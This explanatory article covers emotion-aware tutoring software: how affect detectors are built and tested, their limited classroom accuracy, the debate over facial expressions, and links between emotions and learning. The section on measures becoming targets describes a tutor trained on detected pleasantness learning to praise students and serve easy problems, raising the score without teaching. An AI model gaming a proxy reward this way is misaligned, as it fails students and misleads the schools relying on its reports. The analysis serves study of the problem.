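# Optimizing tutoring systems for learners' detected emotions, and how the signal can be gamed

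## What does it mean to optimize a learner's emotions?

Optimizing a learner's emotions means training or tuning a tutoring system so that the emotion it detects becomes more favourable. An intelligent tutoring system is educational software that guides a student through problems, gives hints and feedback, and chooses what comes next from an estimate of what the student already knows. For roughly their first twenty years, these systems adapted only to knowledge. Since about 2000, researchers have also built tutors that estimate what a learner is feeling from a camera, a microphone, body sensors or the log of clicks and answers, and that respond to the estimate. Some researchers have gone further and optimized the emotion, by turning the estimate into a score that the software learns to raise. Designers hope that a student who feels better will work longer and learn more, but a tutor can also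 make a student look happier without teaching the student anything.

### Affect, valence and engagement

Psychologists do not agree on what an emotion is. In *Emotional Learning Analytics*, D'Mello and Jensen prefer the term "affective state" because scholars still dispute whether some states, such as confusion, count as emotions. Affect here means a person's emotional state at a given moment, including mixtures of feeling and thought, and an affect detector is software that estimates it. In *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of teaching strategies that respond to affect, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues distinguish brief emotions from moods, which last longer and stay in the background, and from traits, such as a hostile disposition that makes anger easier to provoke. They assume that a tutoring system cannot manage long-lasting moods or traits.

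Research on tutoring mostly follows five learning-related states rather than the six basic emotions that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen listed (fear, anger, happiness, sadness, disgust and surprise). Baker, D'Mello and colleagues (2011) point out in *Better to Be Frustrated than Bored* that a student rarely feels fear or sadness in an hour of algebra. The table takes its definitions and most of its classroom signs from their study. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal is how activated the person feels.

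| State | Meaning | In a maths lesson | Valence and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged concentration | Intense, focused involvement in the task | A student leans towards the screen and mouths the steps of a solution | Pleasant; no consensus on arousal |
| Confusion | A noticeable lack of understanding | A student scratches her head, rereads the same line and looks at a neighbour's work | Unpleasant; moderate arousal |
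| Frustration | Dissatisfaction or annoyance | After a third wrong answer, a student sighs deeply and bangs the keyboard | Strongly unpleasant; high arousal |
| Boredom | Weariness or restlessness from lack of interest | A student slouches, chin on palm, and asks to do something else | Unpleasant; low arousal |
| Delight | A high degree of satisfaction | A student claps and calls out "I got it!" | Pleasant; high arousal |

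These signs are less reliable than a table makes them look. Ocumpaugh, Baker and Rodrigo wrote the *Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol (BROMP) 2.0 Technical and Training Manual* to train the classroom observers whose judgments many detectors learn to reproduce. They warn that students working alone often scowl when concentrating, and that a smile can be a sign of frustration. They tell observers to weigh the whole situation, including what the student is working on and saying, because observers agree less when they rely on single cues. Software that has only a camera lacks most of that context, and its estimates are often wrong.

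Engagement, meaning involvement in a task, is an even looser term. Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris (2004), in *School Engagement*, divide it into behavioural engagement (taking part, following the rules, doing the work), emotional engagement (interest, boredom, liking or disliking school) and cognitive engagement (the effort to understand hard ideas). They criticise many definitions for covering only one or two of these components. A student who neatly copies every worked solution into the answer box is engaged behaviourally but hardly at all cognitively. Measures of engagement also differ. A camera records facial expressions, a log records minutes, clicks and return visits, and a questionnaire records the student's own account. A company that advertises a tutor that "raises engagement" tells a school very little unless it says which of these measures went up.

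### From a piano teacher to affect-aware tutors

Rosalind Picard gave the field its name in 1995 in *Affective Computing*, an MIT Media Laboratory technical report that described computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". One example was an imagined computer piano teacher that could read the pupil's face as well as the pupil's playing. It would set harder exercises if the pupil was playing well and enjoying it, and slow down and encourage the pupil if it detected frustration along with many errors. Picard wrote that such a system, whatever the subject, "tries to maximize pleasure and interest, while minimizing distress". Picard's reason was that frustration usually comes before quitting.

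The piano teacher's behaviour in that passage differs from its stated aim. Setting harder exercises for a contented pupil is good teaching, but it may well reduce the pupil's pleasure, and a machine that literally maximized pleasure might never do it. In 1995 this difference was harmless, since nobody was about to give the stated aim to a learning algorithm. Picard did consider misuse. When a student asked whether the subject was better left alone, Picard answered that the worst outcome might be the manipulation of emotion for malicious purposes, which cinema, marketing and politics already practised. That answer doesn't cover a well-meant tutor that drifts into pleasing its pupils because it is scored on how pleased they are.

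Baker and colleagues briefly review the working systems that followed in the next decade. In 2002, Cristina Conati built a probabilistic model that tracked joy and distress in players of an educational game, and she later used its estimates to guide an animated helper. Diane Litman and Scott Silliman's physics tutor ITSPOKE (2004) used the sound and wording of students' speech. At MIT, Picard's group worked on a learning companion that combined facial features, posture, and keyboard and mouse use. Picard (2005) described it as watching mainly for the frustration and boredom that may precede quitting. Affective AutoTutor came next, as a version of a tutor that teaches through typed conversation. It estimated boredom, confusion and frustration from the dialogue and the student's body movements and face, and responded with encouragement and a matching expression on an animated face.

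Cameras and posture sensors are hard to supply to a whole school, so a second line of work used the tutoring software's logs instead. Observers sat in classrooms and noted what each student seemed to feel, and researchers then searched the logs for patterns of answers, pauses and hint requests that matched those notes. These detectors need only the logs, so they are cheap to run on very large numbers of students. D'Mello and Jensen describe a project on Algebra Nation, an online maths platform, in which researchers gathered data from 69,174 students over a semester and trained models on 133,966 of the students' own reports of how they felt.

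### One frown, three uses

What a school gets from an emotion detector depends a good deal on how its output is used. For example, a student using a maths tutor on a classroom laptop has to solve 3(x − 2) = 12. She forgets to multiply the 2 by the 3, and the tutor marks her answer wrong. She frowns, and the software estimates from the camera image that there is a 70 per cent chance she is confused.

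The tutor may simply report its estimate to the teacher. For example, a marker beside the student's name turns yellow on the teacher's tablet, and the teacher walks over, or decides not to because this student always frowns when she is thinking. Aslan, Alyuz and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the Impact of a Real-time, Multimodal Student Engagement Analytics Technology*, tried such a display for a semester with one teacher and two classrooms. A wrong estimate leads to a short, unnecessary walk, since a person who knows the class decides how to respond to the student.

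The estimate may instead trigger a response under a rule the designers have written, such as showing a hint about brackets if confusion stays above 60 per cent for twenty seconds. Affective AutoTutor worked this way, with rules that drew on psychological theory and the advice of expert human tutors. *Engagement Detection and Its Applications in Learning* (Booth, Bosch and D'Mello, 2023) reviews both reactive measures like these and proactive ones, which aim to make the lesson engaging before anything goes wrong. A rule may interrupt a student who was about to find the mistake herself, so D'Mello and Jensen ask for "fail-soft" responses that do no harm when the detector is mistaken. But the rule stays as the designers wrote it, and a teacher who dislikes it can read it and ask for a change.

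In the third arrangement, the tutor learns how to respond to frowns by trial and error instead of following written rules. It tries a hint with one student, an easier problem with the next, and a joke with another, and after each attempt the software checks whether the frown has gone. The tutor then does more of whatever tends to clear frowns. The detector, which used to supply information about the student, is now used to evaluate the tutor. Ocumpaugh and colleagues note that researchers first built their detectors for teacher reports and automated intervention. When a detector is used as a reward instead, any regular mistake it makes shapes what the tutor learns to do. If it classified every scowl as distress, the tutor would slowly learn to interrupt students who scowl because they are concentrating.

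### How a tutor learns from a reward

This third arrangement uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest score. The method has four parts. The state is all the information the software has when it chooses an action, such as the current problem, the student's recent answers, and perhaps the detector's latest estimate. "State" here doesn't mean an emotional state, though it may include one. The action is what the tutor does next. The reward is a number the software receives after the action. The policy is the rule, learned or written, that links states to actions, and training adjusts it so that actions followed by higher rewards become more likely.

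The aim is usually a high total over time rather than the best next reward. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the software tries to maximize the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ near 1 the policy is patient and will accept a low reward now for higher ones later.

This procedure doesn't specify what the reward should be. For a tutor, the reward that best matches the goal is lasting learning, measured by a delayed test that students take without help days or weeks after studying. But a delayed test is a poor training signal because it comes late, takes up class time, and gives one mark for hundreds of separate choices, without showing which hint or problem earned it. Emotion can be detected within seconds, which makes it attractive to an engineer who wants feedback on each action. It can also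 be measured far more often. In the part of Baker and colleagues' study that used AutoTutor, students spent 32 minutes with the tutor and afterwards judged from video what they had been feeling at every 20-second interval. Each student made about 96 of these judgments but took only a single 36-item test of what they had learned. Researchers have trained robot tutors on signals of this sort.

There is decent reason to think that emotion matters to learning. Bored or discouraged students stop working, and so stop learning. D'Mello, writing for the OECD, calls engagement a prerequisite for meaningful learning. Baker and colleagues studied students in the United States and the Philippines using three quite different programs, and found that boredom tended to persist and was associated with poorer learning. D'Mello and Graesser, in *Dynamics of affective states during complex learning*, offer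 a model of how students become bored, in which an obstacle produces confusion, unresolved confusion turns into frustration, and prolonged frustration ends in boredom. If that is right, a well-timed hint could prevent much wasted time, although Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues point out that one of two studies of the model did not support its last step. D'Mello and Jensen describe a study that ran detectors over the old logs of 3,707 school users of a maths tutor and found that the detected states helped predict which of them enrolled in college years later.

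So a tutor that ignores emotion fails to use information that good human teachers use all the time. I would not conclude more than that from the evidence, partly because most of it is correlational, and students may be bored because they have already fallen behind. D'Mello and colleagues think affect is unlikely to cause learning directly. In their account, it influences learning through thinking, as when anxious thoughts take up the working memory that a student needs for the problem. If they are right, a tutor that improves a student's mood without changing how the student thinks would do little to help them learn.

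### When the measure becomes the target

Detected emotion used in this way is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the actual goal. Schools and companies constantly rely on proxies, mostly without trouble, but problems start when there is pressure to improve the proxy itself. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law, as it is now usually stated, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

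Suppose the student with the bracket problem frowns, and the tutor can either ask her to multiply out the bracket again and compare the two lines, or praise her effort and move on to x + 2 = 5. Suppose too (the figures are invented) that redoing the bracket raises the detector's estimate of pleasant feeling by 0.1 on average, while praise and the easy equation raise it by 0.5. Two weeks later, 70 per cent of students who were asked to redo the bracket can handle brackets, compared with 40 per cent of those who were praised and moved on. A policy with detected pleasantness as its reward will learn to choose praise and the easy equation, because that reward doesn't include how well students handle brackets later.

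Setting the discount factor γ near 1, so that future frowns count almost as much as present ones, helps less than one might expect. Training could lead the policy to teach brackets because students who master them today frown less tomorrow, but it could equally lead the policy to never bring them up again, if that reduces frowning most.

Computer scientists call it reward hacking when a system scores high on a proxy through behaviour that does not serve the goal. A tutor is gaming the signal when it raises detected emotion or engagement without a matching gain in learning. Its policy repeats what scored well, without any intent to deceive.

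Education researchers say that students are "gaming the system" when they get through the software by exploiting its features instead of learning the material, for example by trying every possible answer or pressing the hint button until the solution appears. Baker and colleagues had observers record this behaviour, which is associated with poorer learning. Just as these students get correct answers without the knowledge behind them, a tutor that games the emotion signal gets contented faces without helping students learn. The two kinds of gaming can reinforce each other, since a tutor that gives away answers on request may please students who want to avoid the work. The tutor's gaming is harder to notice. Rapid guessing shows up in the log, but when a tutor games the signal, the class looks happy and the score rises, and it takes a later test without help to find out that the students cannot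 do the maths.

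## How accurately can software tell what a learner is feeling?

Affect detectors produce estimates like the 70 per cent probability of confusion in the bracket example. In real classrooms they do better than chance, but not well enough to determine what one student is feeling at one moment. They do best with delight, which shows plainly in the face and body, and considerably worse with boredom and confusion, which give a tutor more reason to change approach.

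### How researchers build a detector

A detector needs a signal that a computer can record while the student works. A webcam records the face and the movements of the head and body. Face-analysis programs usually break an expression down into action units, small muscle movements such as lowering the brow or raising the corners of the lips. A microphone records the pitch and loudness of the voice, typed answers supply words, and the tutoring software's log supplies times, answers and hint requests. In *Says Who?*, Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues used the log of Crystal Island, a game in which middle-school students trace the source of an outbreak. They calculated, for example, how long a student's last action took and how many articles the student had reread.

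In *Affect-Sensitive Instructional Strategies for Synchronous Distance Learning*, Morrison and Fedele (2020) reviewed the options for a US Navy training centre and interviewed twelve specialists. They favour combining facial features with context, such as what the student is saying. When asked for the best single signal, almost all the specialists chose eye tracking.

None of these signals is labeled with an emotion, so people have to supply the labels. Trained observers can do this in the classroom. Under the protocol that Ocumpaugh, Baker and Rodrigo describe, they watch one student at a time out of the corner of the eye for up to twenty seconds, then record the state they judge the student to be in. The software can also ask students how they feel, or someone can label a video afterwards, segment by segment.

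Each method has its own problems. Observers can judge only what a student shows, and older students learn to hide much of what they feel. Students who report their own feelings may answer carelessly or try to look good, and Zambrano and colleagues cite evidence that being asked about a feeling can change it. Video review doesn't interrupt students, but Zambrano and colleagues also mention a project in which students disliked labelling videos of themselves so much that the researchers, Afzal and Robinson, gave up the method.

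A machine-learning program then searches for patterns that link the signal to the labels. Researchers usually train a separate detector for each state, so one distinguishes boredom from everything else and another does the same for frustration. Each detector outputs a number for every short stretch of work, and the designers choose the threshold above which the state counts as detected.

The last step is to test the detector on students whose data was not used to train it. Holding back a few moments from every student is not enough. If a student who is often bored appears in both the training data and the test data, the program can score well by recognizing his face, which won't help it with next year's class.

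### How far do people agree?

Accuracy in this field means agreement with a label, so a good deal depends on how far the people who supply the labels agree with each other. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they agree on every case.

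Observers qualify for the classroom protocol by reaching a kappa of about 0.6 with someone already certified. Observers who meet that standard can still disagree often, especially about the less common states, which are the ones a tutor is supposed to catch. Suppose two observers code the same 100 moments, each records "concentrating" for 80 and "something else" for 20, and they agree on 88. By chance alone they would agree on 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so kappa is 0.20 / 0.32, or about 0.63, and they pass. Yet of the 20 moments that one observer coded as "something else", the other coded only 14 the same way.

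Agreement between observers and students can be far worse. Zambrano and colleagues collected both observations and self-reports from 124 students playing Crystal Island over two days at an urban school. Observers recorded boredom in 4.7 per cent of 1,716 observations, while students chose "bored" in 31.7 per cent of their reports. The figures for concentration were 82.2 per cent and 28.9 per cent. Timing explains some of the gap, because the game mostly asked students how they felt at milestones in the story, whereas observers sampled the whole session.

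The researchers then trained one set of detectors on the observers' labels and another on the students'. They scored the detectors with kappa and the AUC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random true case above a random false one (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). The boredom detector trained on observers' labels reached an AUC of 0.80, and the one trained on students' labels reached 0.67, both respectable for this field. But when the researchers ran the two on the same 15,964 twenty-second clips, their outputs correlated at only 0.09, where 0 means no relation. The student-trained boredom detector correlated more strongly with the observer-trained detector for *confusion*, at 0.17.

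A good AUC, then, shows that a detector reproduces the labels it learned from, and different labels produce different detectors under the same name. Zambrano and colleagues sensibly don't conclude that either group was wrong. A student can work steadily at something that bores her, and an observer will reasonably record concentration. But this is a problem for schools, because a product that "detects boredom" may detect either of two nearly unrelated things.

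The detectors also perform worse than human observers. Zambrano and colleagues' detectors, when trained on labels at their natural frequencies, had kappas between 0.11 and 0.26, well below the 0.6 that human observers must reach before they can start observing.

### A test in a school computer lab

Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues (2016), in *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms*, tested software that detects emotions from faces under ordinary school conditions. They recorded 137 eighth- and ninth-graders in the southeastern United States playing Physics Playground, a game in which students draw ramps, levers and pendulums to steer a ball to a balloon. The students sat in their school's computer lab with $30 webcams on the monitors. They fidgeted, chatted, crowded around each other's screens and occasionally used their phones.

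Certified observers made 1,767 usable records of students' affect over two days of play. The researchers used commercial software to analyze the seconds of video before each record, estimating 19 facial action units and head position, and measured body movement separately. They trained each detector on a random two-thirds of the students, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this 150 times.

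The table gives the detectors' AUCs and error rates. "Hits" are the share of true cases that the detector flagged, and "false alarms" are the share of other moments that it flagged. The last column can be calculated from the three before it.

| State | AUC | How common in the test data | Hits | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 0.610 | 4.1% | 58% | 36% | 6% |
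| Confusion | 0.649 | 2.7% | 42% | 25% | 4% |
| Delight | 0.867 | 2.9% | 69% | 17% | 11% |
| Engaged concentration | 0.679 | 74.7% | 66% | 39% | 83% |
| Frustration | 0.631 | 14.3% | 59% | 37% | 21% |

Rahman, Anam and Yeasin (2020), in *Robust Modeling of Epistemic Mental States*, correctly quote the same five AUCs but object that the data behind them are very limited. The objection is fair for the rare states, because delight and confusion each made up only 2.3 per cent of the original records, or about forty examples. Bosch and colleagues also tried fourteen kinds of machine-learning classifier and several lengths of video, and reported the best result for each state, so the figures may slightly overstate the accuracy.

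Delight stands out because delighted students raise their cheeks and bob their heads, and these movements differ greatly from what students do at other moments. Concentration hardly shows on the face. The most useful facial feature for detecting it, a slight pucker of the lips, differed only trivially between concentrating students and others. Bored students tended to shift away from the screen and look sideways, probably at other students' computers. This is a weaker clue, and curious students can do the same.

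All these figures exclude the 34 per cent of cases in which the software could not find a face because a student had turned away, put a hand to her cheek, moved too fast or sat in bad light. A tutor that relied on the camera would have had no estimate for about a third of the lesson. The missing third is probably not random, since students who fidget and turn round may well be in a different emotional state from those who sit still.

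### An hour of alarms

An advantage of AUC is that it does not depend on how common a state is. But a tutor has to act on individual alarms, and their reliability depends heavily on how rare the state is. Suppose a learner works for an hour, which the software divides into 180 twenty-second intervals, and she is bored in 18 of them. The detector has a sensitivity of 70 per cent, so it raises an alarm in 70 per cent of the bored intervals, and a specificity of 70 per cent, so it raises no alarm in 70 per cent of the others.

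- Correct alarms: 18 × 0.70 = 12.6
- False alarms: 162 × 0.30 = 48.6
- All alarms: 61.2

About 13 of the 61 alarms, or roughly one in five, are correct. The detector also misses about five of the bored intervals. If a tutor offered a livelier problem at each alarm, it would interrupt about 49 times an hour when the student was not bored.

The detector in this example is better than the real one. With Bosch and colleagues' boredom figures, an hour would contain about seven bored intervals, and the detector would raise about 67 alarms, four of them correct. They acknowledge that accuracy is unlikely ever to be perfect. Their example of a fail-soft response is to quietly move an easier level forward instead of telling a student that she seems frustrated.

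Designers can raise the threshold, which gives fewer false alarms but more misses. To make half the alarms correct in the invented example without losing any hits, specificity would have to rise from 70 to about 92 per cent. Designers can also have the system wait for two alarms in a row before it responds. If the detector's errors were independent from one interval to the next, this would cut the false-alarm rate from 30 to 9 per cent and the hit rate during a spell of boredom from 70 to 49 per cent, and nearly two in five alarms would then be correct. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a girl whose resting face resembles other people's boredom will set off the detector repeatedly, even when two alarms in a row are required.

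Detection errors matter less in averages. A weak detector can still show that one lesson is more boring than another across several hundred students, provided its errors are about equally frequent in both lessons. Research on large collections of logs depends on this. The condition fails when one lesson changes how students look without changing how they feel, and a tutor trained on the detector's output would have many chances to select such lessons.

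### Working without a camera

Detectors that use only the log avoid the problem of missing faces but are less accurate. Bosch and colleagues had earlier built a set for Physics Playground from data such as level difficulty, student actions and response times. Its mean AUC was 0.569, against 0.668 for the face detectors. Combining the two gave an AUC of 0.637 and produced an estimate in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for the face detectors alone. The combination seems the better choice for a working classroom.

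Results elsewhere vary widely. In *Sensor-Free Predictive Models of Affect in an Online Learning Environment*, Harrison, Wixon and colleagues used logs from 85 Massachusetts eighth-graders working in MathSpring, a maths tutor. About every five minutes, the software asked students to rate their interest, confidence, excitement or frustration from 1 to 5. The researchers built two models for each emotion, one to separate "not at all" from any higher rating and the other to separate the bottom two ratings from the top three.

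The AUCs ranged from 0.75 for interest down to 0.39 for frustration, which is worse than chance. Only one of the eight models, which predicted whether a student had at least a little interest, was significantly more accurate than always guessing the more common answer. The study was small, with 129 to 154 ratings of each feeling, and Harrison and colleagues call it a first effort. Still, tutors commonly have a response ready for frustration, and here the log was almost no help in detecting it.

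Some newer methods use no emotion labels. *DASKT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates a student's "confidence" from accuracy and response time, "interest" from how often the student does exercises, and "effort" from the number of attempts and the gaps between questions. It uses these to simulate frustration, concentration, boredom and confusion, and finds that adding the simulated states improves predictions of whether a student will get the next question right. This is useful for a program that tracks knowledge, but it is no evidence that the quantity called frustration measures actual frustration, because any good summary of the student's recent work would improve the predictions.

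### New schools and different students

Companies that sell detectors will nearly always sell them to schools that contributed no training data. *Population Validity for Educational Data Mining Models* (2014), by Jaclyn Ocumpaugh and other researchers, tested whether log detectors trained on one group of students work on another, using urban, suburban and rural students. According to Bosch and colleagues, the detectors had an average AUC of 0.65 when trained on all three groups together, but only 0.52, barely better than guessing, when trained on one group and applied to another.

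A much larger study was more encouraging. Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) sorted the 69,174 students of the Algebra Nation project by background and by how they used the platform. Detectors trained on one group worked about as well on the others, and detectors built for a particular group had only a small advantage. The two findings may both be right, because a large and varied body of data makes a detector less likely to learn the habits of a few classrooms, and every student in the larger study was using the same platform. A school can't predict from either finding how a detector will perform when both the students and the software are new.

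One remedy is to collect some fresh labels in each new school. In *Using Past Data to Warm Start Active Machine Learning*, Karumbaiah, Lan and colleagues (2021) tested whether data from earlier schools improves methods in which an algorithm selects the cases that people label next. Starting with the earlier data helped some methods, depending on how urban the new school was, so a school can't count on old data to reduce its labeling work.

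Face detectors have passed some tests of this sort. Bosch and colleagues' detectors lost less than two per cent in accuracy when trained on one day and tested on another. When trained on girls and tested on boys, or the reverse, they had an average AUC of 0.730, close to the 0.724 they reached within one sex. The average was 0.722 when they were trained on students the researchers perceived as white and tested on all the others, or the reverse. This is decent evidence, but it all comes from one school, and the group of other students combined very different backgrounds because there were too few students of each to analyse separately.

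Equal AUCs do not guarantee equal treatment, however. The observers in that study recorded frustration in 17.5 per cent of their observations of girls and 7.4 per cent of those of boys. If the frustration detector had the same hit and false-alarm rates for both, about 25 per cent of its alarms for girls would be correct, compared with about 11 per cent for boys. Boys would receive more than their share of unneeded help even if the detector read their faces without bias.

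Detecting emotions reliably across ages and cultures is harder. Bosch and colleagues tested neither, but they describe work by Grafsgaard and others in which smiles and raised eyelids helped predict how capable middle-school students felt, but not how capable college students felt. Ocumpaugh and colleagues require researchers from a country to help adapt the observers' protocol for use there. When they wrote their manual, only three of the nearly 130 certified observers worldwide had qualified outside their own country. If trained observers who can see the whole classroom seldom manage to apply their skills in another country, a vendor needs strong evidence before assuming that a webcam program will work there.

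Emotion detectors may misread some disabled students. A meta-analysis by Trevisan, Hoskyn and Birmingham (2018) found that autistic people make facial expressions less often and for a shorter time than non-autistic people. A detector trained mainly on non-autistic students would be likely to miss an autistic student's delight, and might well classify a still face as boredom. Students with conditions that affect their facial muscles or the way they move face the same risk. A school that wants to use a detector with any of these students should ask for results from students like them, because a good average across a year group can hide complete failure for two or three people.

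### Why some papers report 90 per cent

Some recent studies claim much better results. *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom* (Jie and Li, 2026) reports 93.3 per cent accuracy in recognizing emotions from images, sound and text together. Luján-Mora (2025) built a detector that runs on students' own phones and laptops and connected it to Moodle, a widely used platform for online courses. Its reported recall, or sensitivity, was 85 per cent. Its reported precision was 87 per cent, meaning that 87 per cent of its positive classifications were right, compared with 6 per cent for boredom in the physics lab.

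Detectors may have improved, and combining several signals should help. But there are ways to reach 90 per cent accuracy without a better detector, and a buyer would want to rule them out before believing the figure.

Plain accuracy is the easiest measure to inflate. In the physics lab, delight appeared in 2.3 per cent of the records, so a program that always answered "not delighted" would have been 97.7 per cent accurate without finding a single delighted student. The real delight detector, which found most of them, was 83 per cent accurate. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how common each state was in the test. Precision also looks much better on a test set with equal numbers of every emotion than it would in a lesson where most students are concentrating.

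Accuracy scores can also be high because the faces are posed. Many collections of training pictures show actors or volunteers who were told to look angry or happy, and who exaggerate. Bosch and colleagues mention a face-analysis program that recognized action units, which are muscle movements, with 90.1 per cent accuracy in posed expressions and 79.9 per cent in spontaneous ones. Those figures don't cover the further step of inferring feelings from the movements. They also describe an experiment by Hoque and others in which people smiled in 10 per cent of cases when acting frustrated, but in 90 per cent when something really frustrated them. A program trained on the acted frustration would classify most of the genuine cases as something cheerful.

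Accuracy also depends on which emotions the software has to tell apart. Happiness, anger and surprise have well-studied expressions, and a program can distinguish them fairly easily in good pictures. But a review of 24 studies, cited by Bosch and colleagues, confirmed that most basic emotions are rare in study sessions, so a system can recognize them well and still be of no use in a lesson. Accuracy is also higher when the contrast is easy. Hoque and others distinguished frustrated smiles from delighted smiles with 92 per cent accuracy, but a tutor must also decide whether a student who is not smiling is bored, puzzled or simply reading.

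Finally, some models are tested on the same data used to train them. In 2009 Arroyo and others followed maths students with cameras, posture sensors, skin sensors and logs, and their best models explained up to 69 per cent of the variation in students' reported excitement. Bosch and colleagues advise caution, because the models had no separate test data and were each based on only 20 to 36 cases. With so few cases and so many measurements, a model can fit chance patterns in the sample. A milder form of this error, using different moments from the same students for both training and testing, is easy to make and hard to detect from a published figure.

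Rahman and colleagues report correlations between 0.794 and 0.913 for states such as interest and concentration, but these measure how well a program tracks the strength of an expression over time, not how accurately it identifies what a learner feels. They also come from videos of two people in conversation, who often use facial expressions deliberately to communicate. A student working alone on a worksheet has nobody to communicate with.

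### Do faces reveal emotions at all?

Psychologists disagree about whether particular facial movements express particular emotions, a question that underlies the engineering. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a long review of the evidence, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They asked whether people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face, whether that face usually means that emotion and not another, and whether the answers hold across cultures and situations.

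Barrett and colleagues found the evidence weak on each count. Adults scowl less than 30 per cent of the time when they are angry, on average, so a program that looks for scowls will miss most anger. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke, so many of the scowls it finds will not indicate anger. Barrett and colleagues accept that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but they deny that anyone can infer anger from a scowl as confidently as the makers of commercial products imply.

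This critique is consistent with the smiles of frustrated people and with the warning to classroom observers that a scowl may be a sign of concentration. Morrison and Fedele, however, say emotion researchers agree that people display the emotion they are experiencing unless they are consciously trying to deceive. Barrett and colleagues clearly disagree, and the claim seems less likely to hold for teenagers in a classroom full of other teenagers.

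Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in the same journal with *Mapping the Passions*. They objected that Barrett and colleagues had tested an old theory of six emotions, each with its own stock face, and that the theory's failure does not show that expressions carry little information. They argued that people reliably distinguish dozens of varieties of emotion, including blends and subtler displays such as an embarrassed smile, when they can use the face, voice and body. In a later study, Cowen, Keltner and others used a trained program to analyze six million videos from 144 countries and found that sixteen kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations across the world.

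That is strong evidence that expressions are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that a tutoring system can tell what a learner is feeling. The study linked faces to situations, such as weddings or fireworks, and did not measure what the people in the videos felt. Designers of a tutoring system already know the situation, since every student in the room is doing the same algebra. They want the camera to detect how the students' feelings differ.

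Builders of classroom detectors can also reply to Barrett that their method doesn't depend on boredom having a distinctive facial expression. Bosch and colleagues let the program find whatever movements went with the observers' labels, and for boredom these were mostly shifts of the head and body. Barrett's critique is a weaker objection to a detector of this kind, which researchers have tested on the sort of student and lesson it is for, than to a product that treats a smile as enjoyment in any setting. An AUC between 0.6 and 0.7 is also about what one would expect if she is right that faces carry some information but not much.

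The reply is weak because observers label emotions partly from the face. A detector can therefore agree with them because both respond to the same expression, even when the student feels something else. Only independent evidence of the feeling could expose the error. The obvious source is the student's own report, though it is imperfect, and in Crystal Island students' reports differed from the observers' records.

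Multimodal language models, which accept images and sound as well as text, may ease some of these limits. A developer can give one the video, the maths problem and the student's typed answers, and ask what the student is probably feeling, without first training it on labelled examples. Such a model could use context much as a human observer does, and its better vision should detect some of the faces that older software missed. It would still need testing against labels from real lessons. If observers find boredom in 5 per cent of moments and students report it in 32 per cent of theirs, a more capable model can match either group more closely, but someone must first decide which group's labels the tutor should rely on.

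## Which emotions go with learning?

Even with a perfect detector, a tutor's designers would have to choose which states it should encourage. In most of the research, boredom goes with poorer results and engaged concentration with better ones. Confusion and frustration go with better results in some studies and worse results in others. Learners so rarely feel delight while studying that researchers know little about how it relates to learning.

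### Boredom and concentration

In *Emotions in Action*, Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for each emotional state, drawing heavily on an earlier review by Karumbaiah and others. Students who spend more time in engaged concentration tend to do better on knowledge tests and state exams, and more of them later enrol in college. A few studies found no such relation, but none found a negative one. Boredom is mostly associated with lower learning gains and exam scores, though some studies found no effect and two learning systems showed a slight positive one.

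Research outside tutoring software has found similar results. In *Activity Achievement Emotions and Academic Performance*, Camacho-Morles and colleagues (2021) combined studies that mostly used questionnaires and found average correlations with performance of 0.27 for enjoyment, −0.25 for boredom, −0.35 for anger and −0.02 for frustration. These correlations are modest. Differences in boredom, for example, account for about 6 per cent of the variation in performance.

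Baker and colleagues offer two reasons why boredom might do more harm than other unpleasant states. The first is that it lasts. They recorded students' states at regular intervals in three programs: AutoTutor, a puzzle game called The Incredible Machine, and the algebra tutor Aplusix. They then calculated how much more likely a student was to be in a state if he had also been in it at the previous observation:

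L = (P(next | previous) − P(next)) / (1 − P(next))

Here P(next) is how common the state is overall, and P(next | previous) is how common it is among students who were in it one observation earlier. An L of 0 means the earlier observation makes no difference, and an L of 1 means the state always continues. For example, if students are bored 5 per cent of the time, an L of 0.21 means a bored student has about a 25 per cent chance of being bored at the next observation.

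| State | AutoTutor (28 US undergraduates) | The Incredible Machine (36 Philippine high-school students) | Aplusix (140 Philippine high-school students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Engaged concentration | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Confusion | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Frustration | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Delight | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Boredom has the highest value in every column. The columns are not directly comparable, because the observations were three minutes apart in Aplusix and followed one another without a break in AutoTutor. The middle column is also uncertain, since observers saw boredom in only eight of the 36 players.

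The second reason is that bored students can go on to game the system, by guessing or misusing help. In Aplusix, students were more likely than chance to be gaming at the observation after a bored one, and no other state had this effect. Observers saw 39 Aplusix students frustrated at least once, and none of them was gaming at the following observation. Baker and colleagues had some reason to expect the opposite, because earlier questionnaires had shown that students who report frustration game more. In The Incredible Machine, the overall effect of boredom was not significant, and all the gaming that followed boredom came from three students who were bored more than a third of the time.

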